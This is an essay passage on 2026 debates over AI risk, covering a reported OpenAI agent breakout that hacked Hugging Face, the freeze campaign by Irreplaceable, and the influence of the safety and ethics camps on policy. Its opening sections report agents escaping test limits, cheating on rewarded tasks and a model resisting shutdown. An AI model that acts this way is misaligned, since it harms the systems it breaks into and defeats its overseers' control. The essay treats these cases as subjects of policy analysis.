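Members of the safety camp mostly saw the AI models' breakout as a small example of the loss of control they had predicted. In *AI models' breakout from human control sparks 'told-you-so' moment* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026), Soares called it a warning shot "to not make them smarter", which he thought would probably take global collaboration. Bengio wanted action to prevent such incidents instead of cleaning up after them. In Government Technology's *AI Agent's Unauthorized Hack Fuels Calls for Stronger Safeguards*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, said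 incidents within one to three years could be far more extreme.

Ethics researchers thought this interpretation was too lenient on OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that the company sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident. She thinks attributing autonomy to the models is convenient for OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products seem unstoppable. In the same article, which Government Technology republished from the Los Angeles Times, Gebru accused the company of "turning one's bad practices into marketing material". A Lawfare article similarly said that OpenAI's apology also served as an advertisement.

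In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic rejects the idea that the break-in was a marketing stunt. OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and ended up with law enforcement involved, which would make little sense as marketing. He accepts that OpenAI is responsible for what its models do, but says this doesn't mean it fully controls them.

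That seems right, since a zoo that leaves a gate open is negligent and the escaped tiger is still dangerous. Even the safety writer thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, called the lack of monitoring a "colossal failure of supervision" on top of the misalignment. The remaining disagreement is about whether ordinary precautions will be enough for stronger systems. Khlaaf's argument suggests that a competent company could contain its agents. But according to Lovely, OpenAI said its models had found several previously unknown software flaws, and ordinary precautions are less reliable against flaws that nobody knows about. Better monitoring might still have caught the agents sooner.

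The industry's response was closer to the boosters' view, though putting these companies in that camp is an inference. Platformer reports that Nvidia, the chipmaker, formed an alliance of more than 40 organizations to share open security tools. Limits on the best American models had kept Hugging Face from using them against the attackers, so it had turned to Chinese ones. Nvidia also led a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and Zuckerberg and Musk supported it. Musk had signed the 2023 call for a pause, so his support for this letter doesn't make him a reliable booster.

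John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay and her colleagues that the capabilities that let models attack computers also help people defend them. On this view, companies should give defenders more capable AI. Platformer's columnist agrees that defenders need open models but regards the alliance mostly as lobbying. A company that releases a model openly can't take it back or suspend the account of a person who misuses it.

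In response, Lovely agreed with the safety camp about AI's dangers but objected to its priorities. He called the incident the most potent illustration yet of the belief that AI is unpredictable and becomes more dangerous as it improves. But he thought nobody should have needed such a warning, because the attempt to build labour-replacing machines is also "democratically illegitimate". Better containment wouldn't meet this objection, since a company could contain its agents perfectly and still be preparing to replace people who had no say.

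Reformers weren't alone in looking to law and policy. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called the incident evidence of a huge blind spot in AI policy. Marcus, who has long doubted language models, also called for legal change in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*. He wanted the industry to slow down or pause and thought it would do so only if governments made companies clearly liable for harm. People can therefore support much of the reform programme without accepting its premise about how powerful AI is.

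### Whether the cases have a common cause

The cases only partly support Lovely's claim of a common cause. In both, a company ran a system that did something its makers apparently hadn't intended. But Soares's explanation, that nobody can reliably give AI the right goals, also covers both cases, so their resemblance doesn't favour Lovely's explanation over his.

A better test is to look for similar failures under less commercial pressure. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, ran hacking tests in late July 2026. *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control of Rogue Hacker* (Lovely, 2026) reports that agents went beyond the limits of the tests in 10 of 122 runs. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs (21%) with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 runs (3%) with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

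So an organization can lose control of an AI agent even without competitors. Competing companies did train both models, as Lovely could reply, but his own explanation of the incidents is mostly technical. Companies reward models for completing tasks, which makes the models more capable but also teaches them to cheat. Once models are good enough at hacking, cheating sometimes means breaking into real computers. A publicly owned laboratory would also want AI that completes tasks, so it might use the same training and get the same result.

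Mythos 5 caused most of the trouble, even though Lovely says that its developer, Anthropic, has the best reputation for safety among frontier companies. This is also evidence against the claim that carelessness was the main cause, because if it were, you would expect Anthropic's model to behave better. The evidence is weak, since the models may have differed in ability or faced different tasks, and a good reputation doesn't guarantee good practice.

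Lovely quotes Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research and seems to think both explanations are partly right. Ladish found that an OpenAI model resisted being shut down before it had finished its tasks. He guessed that OpenAI hadn't trained it much to accept shutdown because the company "didn't care about that". Reformers expect this kind of neglect. But Ladish also thought that developers couldn't reliably control what goals a model ends up with, even if they tried, which is MIRI's argument.

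The evidence for a shared lack of accountability is better. According to the Los Angeles Times article, AI ethicists pointed out that the break-in would have been a crime if a human had done it, yet OpenAI and Hugging Face presented their response as a collaboration. In the Raine case, the parents had to sue after their son's death. Stronger liability might have made OpenAI more careful in both cases, but the British institute's failure suggests that this might not have been enough, since a public body with every reason to be careful still made mistakes. However, the institute published a 35-page report within a week of discovering the problem, which Lovely thinks compares well with OpenAI's first account.

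Neither case provides much evidence about concentrated power. To test that part of the claim, researchers would need to compare accident rates at large and small developers whose systems had similar abilities. If smaller companies had accidents as often, breaking up the largest ones would do little for safety, though it might still help workers and customers.

### Other arguments for governance

Others argued before the reformers that technical work alone can't make AI safe. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had briefly led the White House's science office, did so in "AI safety on whose terms?", a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They called for a sociotechnical approach, which means studying AI together with the people and institutions around it. They took both current and potential dangers seriously without predicting how soon AI would match human abilities.

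Their remedy was to widen the group that decides what counts as a danger and whose values AI should serve, so that technologists don't settle these questions alone. Applied to the Raine case, this would mean studying teenagers, families and mental health services as well as ChatGPT's answers. (This application is an inference.)

Lovely would probably agree with nearly all of this, but he might disagree with Lazar and Nelson when a fair process reaches the wrong answer. They were mainly concerned with who makes AI safe and how, whereas Lovely already opposes one particular use of the technology. If a well-informed and representative public chose to automate nearly all work, Lazar and Nelson's approach would give no obvious reason to object. Lovely considers that goal bad, but his demand for public consent would seem to oblige him to accept the decision too, provided scientists agreed that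 it was safe.

The AI Now Institute, a research organization in New York, is much more sceptical about AI systems. Khlaaf says that the agents at Hugging Face had no autonomy or intent. The institute's 2025 report *Artificial Power* argues that whether people find ChatGPT useful matters less than whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. The institute favours stronger competition law, firm limits on how companies collect data and monitor workers, and organizing by workers and local communities.

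Reformers could support most of those measures. But AI Now thinks that describing AI as extremely powerful helps the companies selling it, and Lovely describes it that way throughout his book. He would answer that critics who deny what AI can do will be unprepared when employers start using it to replace people. If Khlaaf is right, companies need to follow good engineering practice, regulators need to check that they do, and a worldwide halt would be an excessive response to a failure that ordinary care could have prevented.

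The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson share Lovely's concern with work but expect much less from the technology. In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, they argue that new machines don't automatically make workers better off. The outcome depends on whether companies use the machines to replace people or to make them more productive, and that depends on who has the power to decide.

They are particularly worried about "so-so" automation, which replaces workers without doing the job much better or more cheaply. Suppose a machine can do the work of a $20-an-hour employee for $19 an hour. The employee loses $20 an hour in wages, but the employer saves only $1, which leaves little for lower prices or new jobs. If the machine cost $2 an hour, the employer would save $18, and some of that money might create work elsewhere. So mediocre AI could be worse for workers than very good AI,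 at least while there are other jobs that only people can do.

Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to steer technology towards helping workers. They say that the American tax system favours machines because it taxes wages more heavily than equipment and software. They would correct this, fund research into tools that make workers more useful, break up the largest technology companies and strengthen workers' organizations.

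Lovely has the same aim but doubts the premise that people will always have something to contribute. An Obsoleting Machine could also do the new jobs, so cheaper automation would no longer create work for people. Better taxes would only slow the losses if such a machine is coming. Otherwise, Acemoglu and Johnson's programme is more practical than a halt, because governments can change taxes one country at a time.

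### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with reformers about both the technology and the remedy. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, they say they expect AI to replace jobs slowly because, even after a model gains an ability, companies have to build products around it, reorganize their work and deal with regulation.

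They don't apply the same reasoning to crime, since an attacker needn't wait for an organization to adopt AI. Their main remedy is to strengthen resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, which helps wherever the danger comes from. In cybersecurity, this includes paying people who report flaws, fixing software faster and helping hospitals, schools and power grids test their defences. To guard against biological weapons, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biology products.

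The alternative is to prevent people from getting dangerous AI at all, which they compare to controlling nuclear weapons. Inspectors can track enriched uranium, but AI has no similar physical bottleneck, and restrictions can delay others by a few months at most. The policy would also depend on a single barrier. If that barrier stops 95% of attackers, and three separate defences each stop 70%, then 5% get past the barrier and 2.7% get past all three defences. If the barrier fails, every attacker gets through, but if one of the three defences fails, only 9% do. Real defences wouldn't be completely independent, so these figures somewhat overstate the resilience of having three.

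Narayanan and Kapoor direct most of their criticism at what they call extraordinary interventions. A policy is more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens those who aren't directly responsible or bypasses the normal democratic process. They warn that governments that start by restricting one model may go on to require licenses for all of them. They cite the American government's past attempts to limit encryption software as an example of overreach. The government eventually gave up most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

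They admit that resilience requires many public bodies to work together, which the United States is bad at. Restricting a few companies is easier, but they still prefer to fix the normal process because that would also help with the next technology.

Hugging Face's trouble with American models gives them some support. Schneier argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that blocking what models can do hampers security research and gives attackers an advantage. That is a good reason to let more defenders use capable models, but it doesn't settle whether everyone should be able to download them.

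Reformers make two objections to relying on resilience. Stronger computer security can protect people from attackers, but it doesn't help a clerk whose employer lawfully replaces her with AI. Resilience also assumes that people can recover, whereas Lovely thinks labour-replacing machines would irreversibly affect everyone, wherever they were built. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that companies adopt AI slowly enough for governments to respond, so the two sides differ mainly in their forecasts.

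The break-in at Hugging Face gives them some common ground. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mostly about people misusing AI, but in this case the company testing the agents was directly responsible and the harm had already happened. Legislation on how companies must contain and monitor such tests would hardly count as extraordinary by Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria. A ban on labour-replacing machines would still count as extraordinary, because it would restrict companies before anyone had built such a machine.

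## From the argument to a movement: the demand for a freeze

A government is unlikely to ban a machine that nobody has built unless many voters want it to. In *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, Lovely (2026) argues that people can stop the Obsoleting Project outright if they organize. He sits on the board of Irreplaceable, a new campaign group, and is giving it his share of the royalties from *Obsolete*.

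### Irreplaceable and its plan

Irreplaceable launched on 28 August 2026 with veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*. Phil Aroneanu is the founder and executive director of its education fund. Irreplaceable promises to win "a say" in how people use AI, "a stake" in the economy it produces, and "a slowdown", by which it means preventing systems that pose existential risks.

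Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out a timetable for bringing binding rules into force by 1 January 2030. In 2026 the group gathers people already angry about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and what AI is doing to children. In 2027 labour, consumer, child safety and climate organizations agree on a federal agenda. In 2028 candidates have to take a position, and in 2029 a new president and Congress face pressure to act within their first hundred days.

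The group is recruiting people before it has settled on a law. That lets its partners help write the agenda they will campaign for, but people who join now can't know exactly what they will be supporting. The timetable is also slow for anyone who expects AI to advance quickly. If AI can automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, as some extrapolations that Chan and colleagues cite suggest, the rules would arrive about eighteen months later.

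Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed 18 partners at first and 22 in a later version. They include:

- National Nurses United, the only trade union on the list
- Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch, which campaign on the environment
- Women's March and UltraViolet, which campaign on women's rights
- Stop the AI Race and Humans in Control, which campaign on the dangers of AI

Many of the partners are on the American left, and none is obviously conservative. The page combines the concerns of the safety and ethics camps. It quotes AI researchers who fear extinction, then accuses the companies of "stealing our work, destroying jobs, wrecking our climate".

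Protos, which mostly covers cryptocurrency, is suspicious of the campaign. It reports that Irreplaceable offered organizers $2,000 a week and names no donors on its public pages. One of Irreplaceable's strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, and the founder of an AI safety fellowship said Irreplaceable started there. Protos cites a sceptic who called the campaign astroturfing, a fake grassroots movement.

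Unions and political parties pay organizers too, so the wages don't show that the protesters were insincere. The missing donor list is a fairer complaint, since the group wants the public to decide. If Irreplaceable did grow out of the Center for AI Safety, the movement for AI reform is less separate from the safety camp than Lovely's account of a fourth position suggests.

### What the freeze would stop

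The slogan is "Freeze AI Now", but descriptions of the demand differ. Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* relies on information from Irreplaceable, and WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause* gives a slightly longer version of the demand. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* quotes Aroneanu and describes a lawsuit that Irreplaceable's education fund filed with three other groups.

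| Version | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers, in Fox 5 DC | AI development | The public has a voice in it |
| Organizers, in WTXL | New AI development | The public has more say and a share of the benefits, and safety protections are stronger |
| Aroneanu | Frontier AI development | The technology is under control, and Americans have a say and a stake |
| The lawsuit | New models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI | Guardrails are in place |

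Aroneanu's version is probably the best guide. "Frontier" suggests that people could keep using today's chatbots and small specialized programs could continue. But he sets no threshold, such as an amount of computing power, so a company couldn't tell whether its next model was allowed. Fox 5 DC also describes the aim as a freeze on building data centres, which is a different policy because companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have.

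None of the versions has an end date, and it's unclear whether a law would be enough to give the public "a say" or whether that would take a referendum. By contrast, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sets conditions that anyone could check. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that the bill would pause the most powerful systems until a new federal department is fully staffed and has written safety rules.

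The freeze also falls short of what Lovely wants. If Congress passed strict safety rules and gave every citizen shares in the AI companies, Aroneanu's conditions would arguably be met, and the companies could resume building machines that replace human labour. The freeze may be a sensible compromise, since a nurses' union and a climate group can both support it without agreeing on what should follow.

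The groups are suing to get a freeze without waiting for Congress. They argue that companies that knowingly develop systems that pose catastrophic risks are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the public at large. Their evidence includes the executives' own warnings. A company that has called its technology a danger to humanity will find it awkward to deny this in court, though a judge may still think the decision belongs to legislators.

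### The walkout of 20 October

On Tuesday 20 October 2026, students and workers walked out to demand the freeze. Many protesters added local concerns. Students at Florida A&M talked about surveillance and employers who let software reject job applicants. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reports that the organizer at the Colorado School of Mines worried about cheating, the climate and jobs for programmers, and that the Denver organizer wanted a statewide moratorium.

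Protesters in Boston went to the Massachusetts State House, where the president of the state teachers' association asked for "educators, not ed-tech", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). Others rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters, and KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) says the nationwide protest also called on Congress to regulate AI.

UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, based on a France 24 report, describes protests in more than 50 cities. Organizers had predicted more than 50 campuses or locations, so the figure may have come from them. Earlier, they had been recruiting staff for walkouts at more than 100 colleges.

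Nobody seems to have published a national headcount. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports dozens of students at SUNY Purchase, a state college. If 60 places had averaged 100 people each, which is only a guess, the total would have been 6,000.

Neither the White House nor Congress seems to have responded to the walkout. Their general position was already clear in September, when industry leaders called for a slowdown. President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The House was due to be away until after the midterm elections, so few of its members would be in Washington the week the protesters had picked.

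### The Nuclear Freeze

Lovely sets out his historical model in *Freeze AI!*, an article in The Nation adapted from his book. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, wrote a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the vehicles that deliver them. Neither side would have to give up weapons it already had. Forsberg thought most people avoided campaigns about single weapons, which involved technical arguments and asked only one side to act.

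Activists put the idea on the ballot in three Massachusetts districts that year, and 59% of voters supported it, though Ronald Reagan also carried those districts. Later ballot measures covered about a third of the American electorate and passed almost everywhere. On 12 June 1982, an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York. In 1983 the House of Representatives passed a symbolic freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

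Reagan entered office as a critic of arms control. By April 1982 he was telling protesters "I'm with you", though he later claimed without evidence that the movement was a Soviet plot. His national security adviser wrote that the activists had the administration's attention and that this "should be kept secret". After watching *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. In 1986 he and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted a formal freeze, but they eventually cut their arsenals by more than 80%.

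Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves. Lovely relies on Henry Maar, who thinks public demand and antinuclear activism made the peace of the late 1980s possible. In *The Reagan Reversal*, Beth Fischer gives more weight to shocks in late 1983, including the film and a NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet leaders. Paul Lettow argues that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for decades. Others credit Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, or the American military build-up.

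The dates don't settle whether the protests led to the treaties. The movement peaked in 1982 and 1983, but the first treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles came in 1987, when the marches had faded. The protests might have worked slowly by changing what a president could safely say, or the arms cuts might have come without them once Moscow had a leader who wanted a deal. The White House's private alarm is good evidence that the protests affected Reagan's rhetoric, but weaker evidence that they caused the treaties. Irreplaceable claims much more when it says that a million people filled Central Park "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink".

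### How well the comparison fits AI

A freeze depends on being able to check compliance. In the 1980s, seismographs could detect most underground nuclear tests and satellites could photograph missile silos, though it was harder to verify that nobody was making warheads. Large data centres are also visible from above and use a lot of electricity, but they look much the same whether their chips are running a model for customers or training a stronger one. Inspectors would need access to the hardware or to records of its use. Verifying an AI freeze is therefore probably possible for the largest projects, but it would require more cooperation from the companies than counting silos required from the military.

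The number of actors is a bigger difference. Forsberg needed agreement from two governments, and she thought the demand was popular because it bound both. Irreplaceable plans to win federal legislation, and its lawsuit targets five American companies, but neither would stop a Chinese developer. Lovely thinks an international treaty is possible, but the campaign he supports has so far copied the Nuclear Freeze's name without its most important feature, the demand that both sides stop. Its opponents can therefore say that it would hand the lead to China, which would be much harder to argue if the freeze applied to both countries.

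Commercial stakes also make AI harder to stop. Arms makers profited from the nuclear build-up, but governments placed the orders and could cancel them. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, cites reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade and can't cancel about 80% of that, so it would still owe some $414 billion even if a freeze stopped it from training new models. It could keep selling its existing models, but investors are paying for growth. There would be fewer such commitments if a freeze came sooner.

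Polls showed 70% or more support for the Nuclear Freeze. The AI campaign also starts with widespread public concern, but it has yet to show that it can get large numbers of people onto the streets. The one million people who marched in 1982 were about 0.4% of Americans, and the same share today would be about 1.5 million. They marched on a Saturday, however, while joining the 2026 walkout meant leaving class or work.

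### Marches, hunger strikes and unions

Activists had been trying other tactics for years before the walkout. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023 to halt the development of dangerous frontier AI, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, whose open letter inspired the name, is now PauseAI's largest funder.

PauseAI relies on persuasion and lawful protest. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes a British volunteer who put her astrophysics degree on hold to hand out leaflets and give talks. Da Rui and Fournes argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the safety camp has badly neglected this sort of work, and that it could make governance efforts more likely to succeed.

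Early in 2026 PauseAI marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to make legally binding decisions about AI. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* estimates that 300 people attended at the peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. Frieda Lurken, who co-founded both Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion, said both the safety and ethics sides had good points.

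Other activists think politeness is too easy to ignore. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) profiles Guido Reichstadter, who helped found Stop AI because he favoured civil resistance, which PauseAI doesn't allow. In September 2025 he went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters for 30 days. The press covered it, but the company didn't respond.

PauseAI has broken with PauseAI US, a separate organization led by Holly Elmore. The LessWrong discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* attributes to Elmore the view that angry confrontation can start to change minds and brings in donations and recruits. Scholars of protest call a related idea the radical flank effect. Militants can make moderates look reasonable, but they can also put people off the whole cause. After an attack on Sam Altman in April 2026, both PauseAI and Stop AI had to explain that the suspect had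 never been a member, though he had used PauseAI's chat server.

Stop the AI Race makes a narrower demand. It wants the head of every major AI lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) reports that about 400 people marched for this in San Francisco on 11 July, up from nearly 200 in March. Sloan (2026) says in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he wouldn't have joined a march about AI being bad, but the elegance of this demand won him over.

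This demand is closer to Forsberg's idea than a national freeze is, since no lab has to stop alone. A chief executive who sincerely wants a pause loses little by making the promise. But one refusal releases all the other labs from theirs. If eight major labs each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance of all eight agreeing would be only about 17% (0.8⁸). Agreement by some labs would probably encourage others, improving the odds. The demand doesn't specify who decides whether a rival's pause is credible.

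AI workers can pressure their companies from inside. Google DeepMind's employees in Britain voted to unionize in 2026, "but not for higher pay", as Lovely put it in a headline that May. The *Financial Times* had reported a year earlier that about 300 of the company's London staff wanted to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. So the vote may have had more to do with military customers than with extinction or a freeze. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* describes a similar campaign at Microsoft, No Azure for Apartheid, which has protested against sales to the Israeli military.

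Lovely's headline also said that AI workers' power was near its peak, presumably because a strike hurts a company only while it needs the strikers. If AI takes over more of the research, as Anthropic's figures suggest is happening, researchers will lose their leverage, just like the workers their products are meant to replace.

### What the polls measure

Polls show a good deal of worry about AI, but the wording of the question matters. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% felt both equally. Someone annoyed by customer service chatbots could choose "more concerned" without wanting a freeze.

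According to UA.News, France 24 reported that a significant share of Americans support a moratorium and cited a study in which 71% believed AI would lead to job losses. UA.News doesn't give the wording, and people who expect job losses might still not want a moratorium, because they think the losses are worth it or can't be prevented.

Poll questions that make people choose are more useful. In the spring of 2025 Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. 80% preferred the rules and 9% preferred speed. That is strong support for regulation, but people who favour safety rules don't necessarily want to halt development. The Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence came closer to measuring support for a freeze, but its question was about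 a future machine and left out the possible downsides of stopping.

Respondents give up nothing by answering these questions, whereas a protest takes an afternoon and a vote means giving up another candidate. The Nuclear Freeze shows that many people can support a policy and still vote for a candidate who doesn't. Every major Democrat in the 1984 presidential primaries endorsed the freeze, but Reagan, who didn't, won 49 states and about 59% of the popular vote. If 70% of voters supported the freeze, at least 29% both supported it and voted for Reagan (70 + 59 − 100).

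Pollsters can get closer to voting behaviour by asking people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. When Gallup did this in December 1983, days after *The Day After* aired, 24% named nuclear war, nearly four times the share in July. Reagan still won eleven months later. To find out whether Irreplaceable's plan for 2028 could work, a pollster would have to ask people whether they would vote against a candidate they otherwise liked because the candidate opposed a freeze.

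## How the camps shaped official institutions and their vocabulary

The walkout of October 2026 seems to have had no effect on officials. The older camps had been influencing them more quietly for years by supplying wording for official documents, paying for staff or taking government posts, and pressing governments to set up new bodies.

Shared vocabulary is weak evidence that a camp influenced a government. The two may agree because the camp persuaded officials, because officials reached the same view on their own, or because both reacted to the same event, such as the release of ChatGPT. Oldenburg and Papyshev find traces of the camps' ideas in policies from Brussels to Washington, but say it's unclear how the ideas got there. Better evidence would be a passage that officials copied, an admission from someone who helped with a draft, or a decision that changed after a particular person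 lobbied.

### Britain and the word "frontier"

In March 2023, the British government's white paper on AI treated existential risk as unlikely and said little about it. By June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was planning a global summit on AI safety. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) connects his announcement with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, published about a week earlier. But Sunak had also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, so the companies may have influenced him as much as the researchers did.

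The word "frontier" is easier to trace. In July 2023 researchers from several AI policy groups and staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft published a paper on regulating "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank whose staff helped write it, wrote in a memo that it had presented the paper to Sunak's advisers. In September the government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and said the summit would focus on frontier AI. That sequence is fairly good evidence of influence, though the government disputed that effective altruists were shaping its policy.

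At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, called for testing and named "misuse and issues of control" as problems to prevent. These are the safety camp's terms and remedies. The opening paragraph of the text published by the UK government (2023) is broader and mentions human rights, economic growth and public trust.

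Negotiators also softened the wording. According to Fortune (2023), an October draft described frontier capabilities as "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous". The final version calls the systems "potentially harmful", a milder phrase that could also cover a biased hiring program.

### Biden's order drew on two camps

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), two days before the summit. He wrote in it that irresponsible uses of AI had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities", and he mentioned hiring, housing and healthcare. He said the order built on earlier work, including the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House science office had published in 2022. Alondra Nelson led the work on the Blueprint, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who calls talk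 of cataclysmic AI "speculative science fiction", co-wrote it. The ethics camp therefore had documented influence too, since people who shared its concerns wrote a White House policy that the president cited.

Other parts of the order matched the safety camp's concerns. A letter from Senator Reed's office (2024) notes the order's focus on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on testing for these risks. It also required developers to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

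Oldenburg and Papyshev object that this threshold equates size with danger and reduces governance to technical containment, leaving out harms to workers. That is a reasonable criticism of the threshold but not of the whole order. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, also lists measures on privacy, algorithmic discrimination and labour disruption. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which removed both camps' provisions.

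### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's proposed AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems mainly by use. Software that screens job applicants, for example, would count as high-risk. This approach suited the ethics camp, which judges a system by what it does to particular people.

The political scientist Onur Bakiner studied 302 responses to that draft. As Oldenburg and Papyshev summarize his findings, respondents disagreed about three things:

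- what AI fundamentally is, and how it relates to society, politics and law
- how far law can or should guide technological progress
- how much legislators should intervene in scientific and technical debates

Different kinds of respondents described their concerns differently, and they also disagreed with the lawmakers about how AI's characteristics should affect regulation. In a hypothetical example, a software company might call a hiring program an ordinary statistical tool and ask for ordinary product rules, while a civil rights group might call it a way to exercise power over applicants and ask for a right of appeal. The two would disagree about what the law was regulating even before they discussed a specific clause.

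The study is good evidence of how people framed the issue, but not of which camp won. People who are content with a draft have less reason to write in, so the responses were likely to conflict somewhat with lawmakers' views, whoever had influenced the lawmakers. The responses also came before ChatGPT, before the public quarrel of 2023, and before legislators added the rules that interest the safety camp most.

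Those rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, so it would have fallen under the European rule but not the American one. Developers must test models that pose systemic risk, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

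The preamble to the Act contains one of the clearest cases of borrowed wording. It lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that appears word for word in the Bletchley Declaration. European legislators evidently took it from there, attributing it to "international approaches". The safety camp's idea thus entered a binding law through a summit declaration. But the same passage also lists bias, discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy.

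The Future of Life Institute argued in 2021 that the Act should cover general-purpose systems, and the Act eventually did. This on its own is weak evidence of the institute's influence, because legislators would probably have had to consider such systems anyway after ChatGPT's release.

The evidence is stronger for the code of practice, a voluntary guide published in July 2025 for meeting the Act's requirements. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted it, so a leading member of the safety camp helped write official guidance. Developers who follow the code must assess four risks in every case: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Early drafts also had large-scale discrimination on the main list, but the drafters later removed it. The Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin in August 2026.

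In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) see a structural tension in combining a binding Act with a voluntary code. (Technosolutionism is the belief that technology can solve social problems.) On their reading, neither the safety camp nor the ethics camp has displaced the industry's view of AI.

### Paris, Washington and New Delhi

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the name. According to The Week (2026), the final declaration had 61 signatories, including China, India and the African Union, and prioritized "safe, ethical, open, and inclusive" AI. The signatories also raised energy use, the future of work and market concentration, which the ethics camp had been discussing for years. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign, partly because it thought the text did too little on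 national security.

The communiqué leaned towards the ethics camp, but officials weren't necessarily following that camp in practice. ORF (2025), an Indian think tank, notes that the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, told the same summit that the EU needed to cut red tape. She also announced €200 billion to speed up the development and adoption of AI, a commitment that leaned towards the boosters.

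In America's AI Action Plan, published that July, the administration adopted the boosters' goals of faster building and less regulation. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risk. But it kept some of the safety camp's remedies, calling for research into how to understand and control AI systems and for government tests of frontier models for national security risks.

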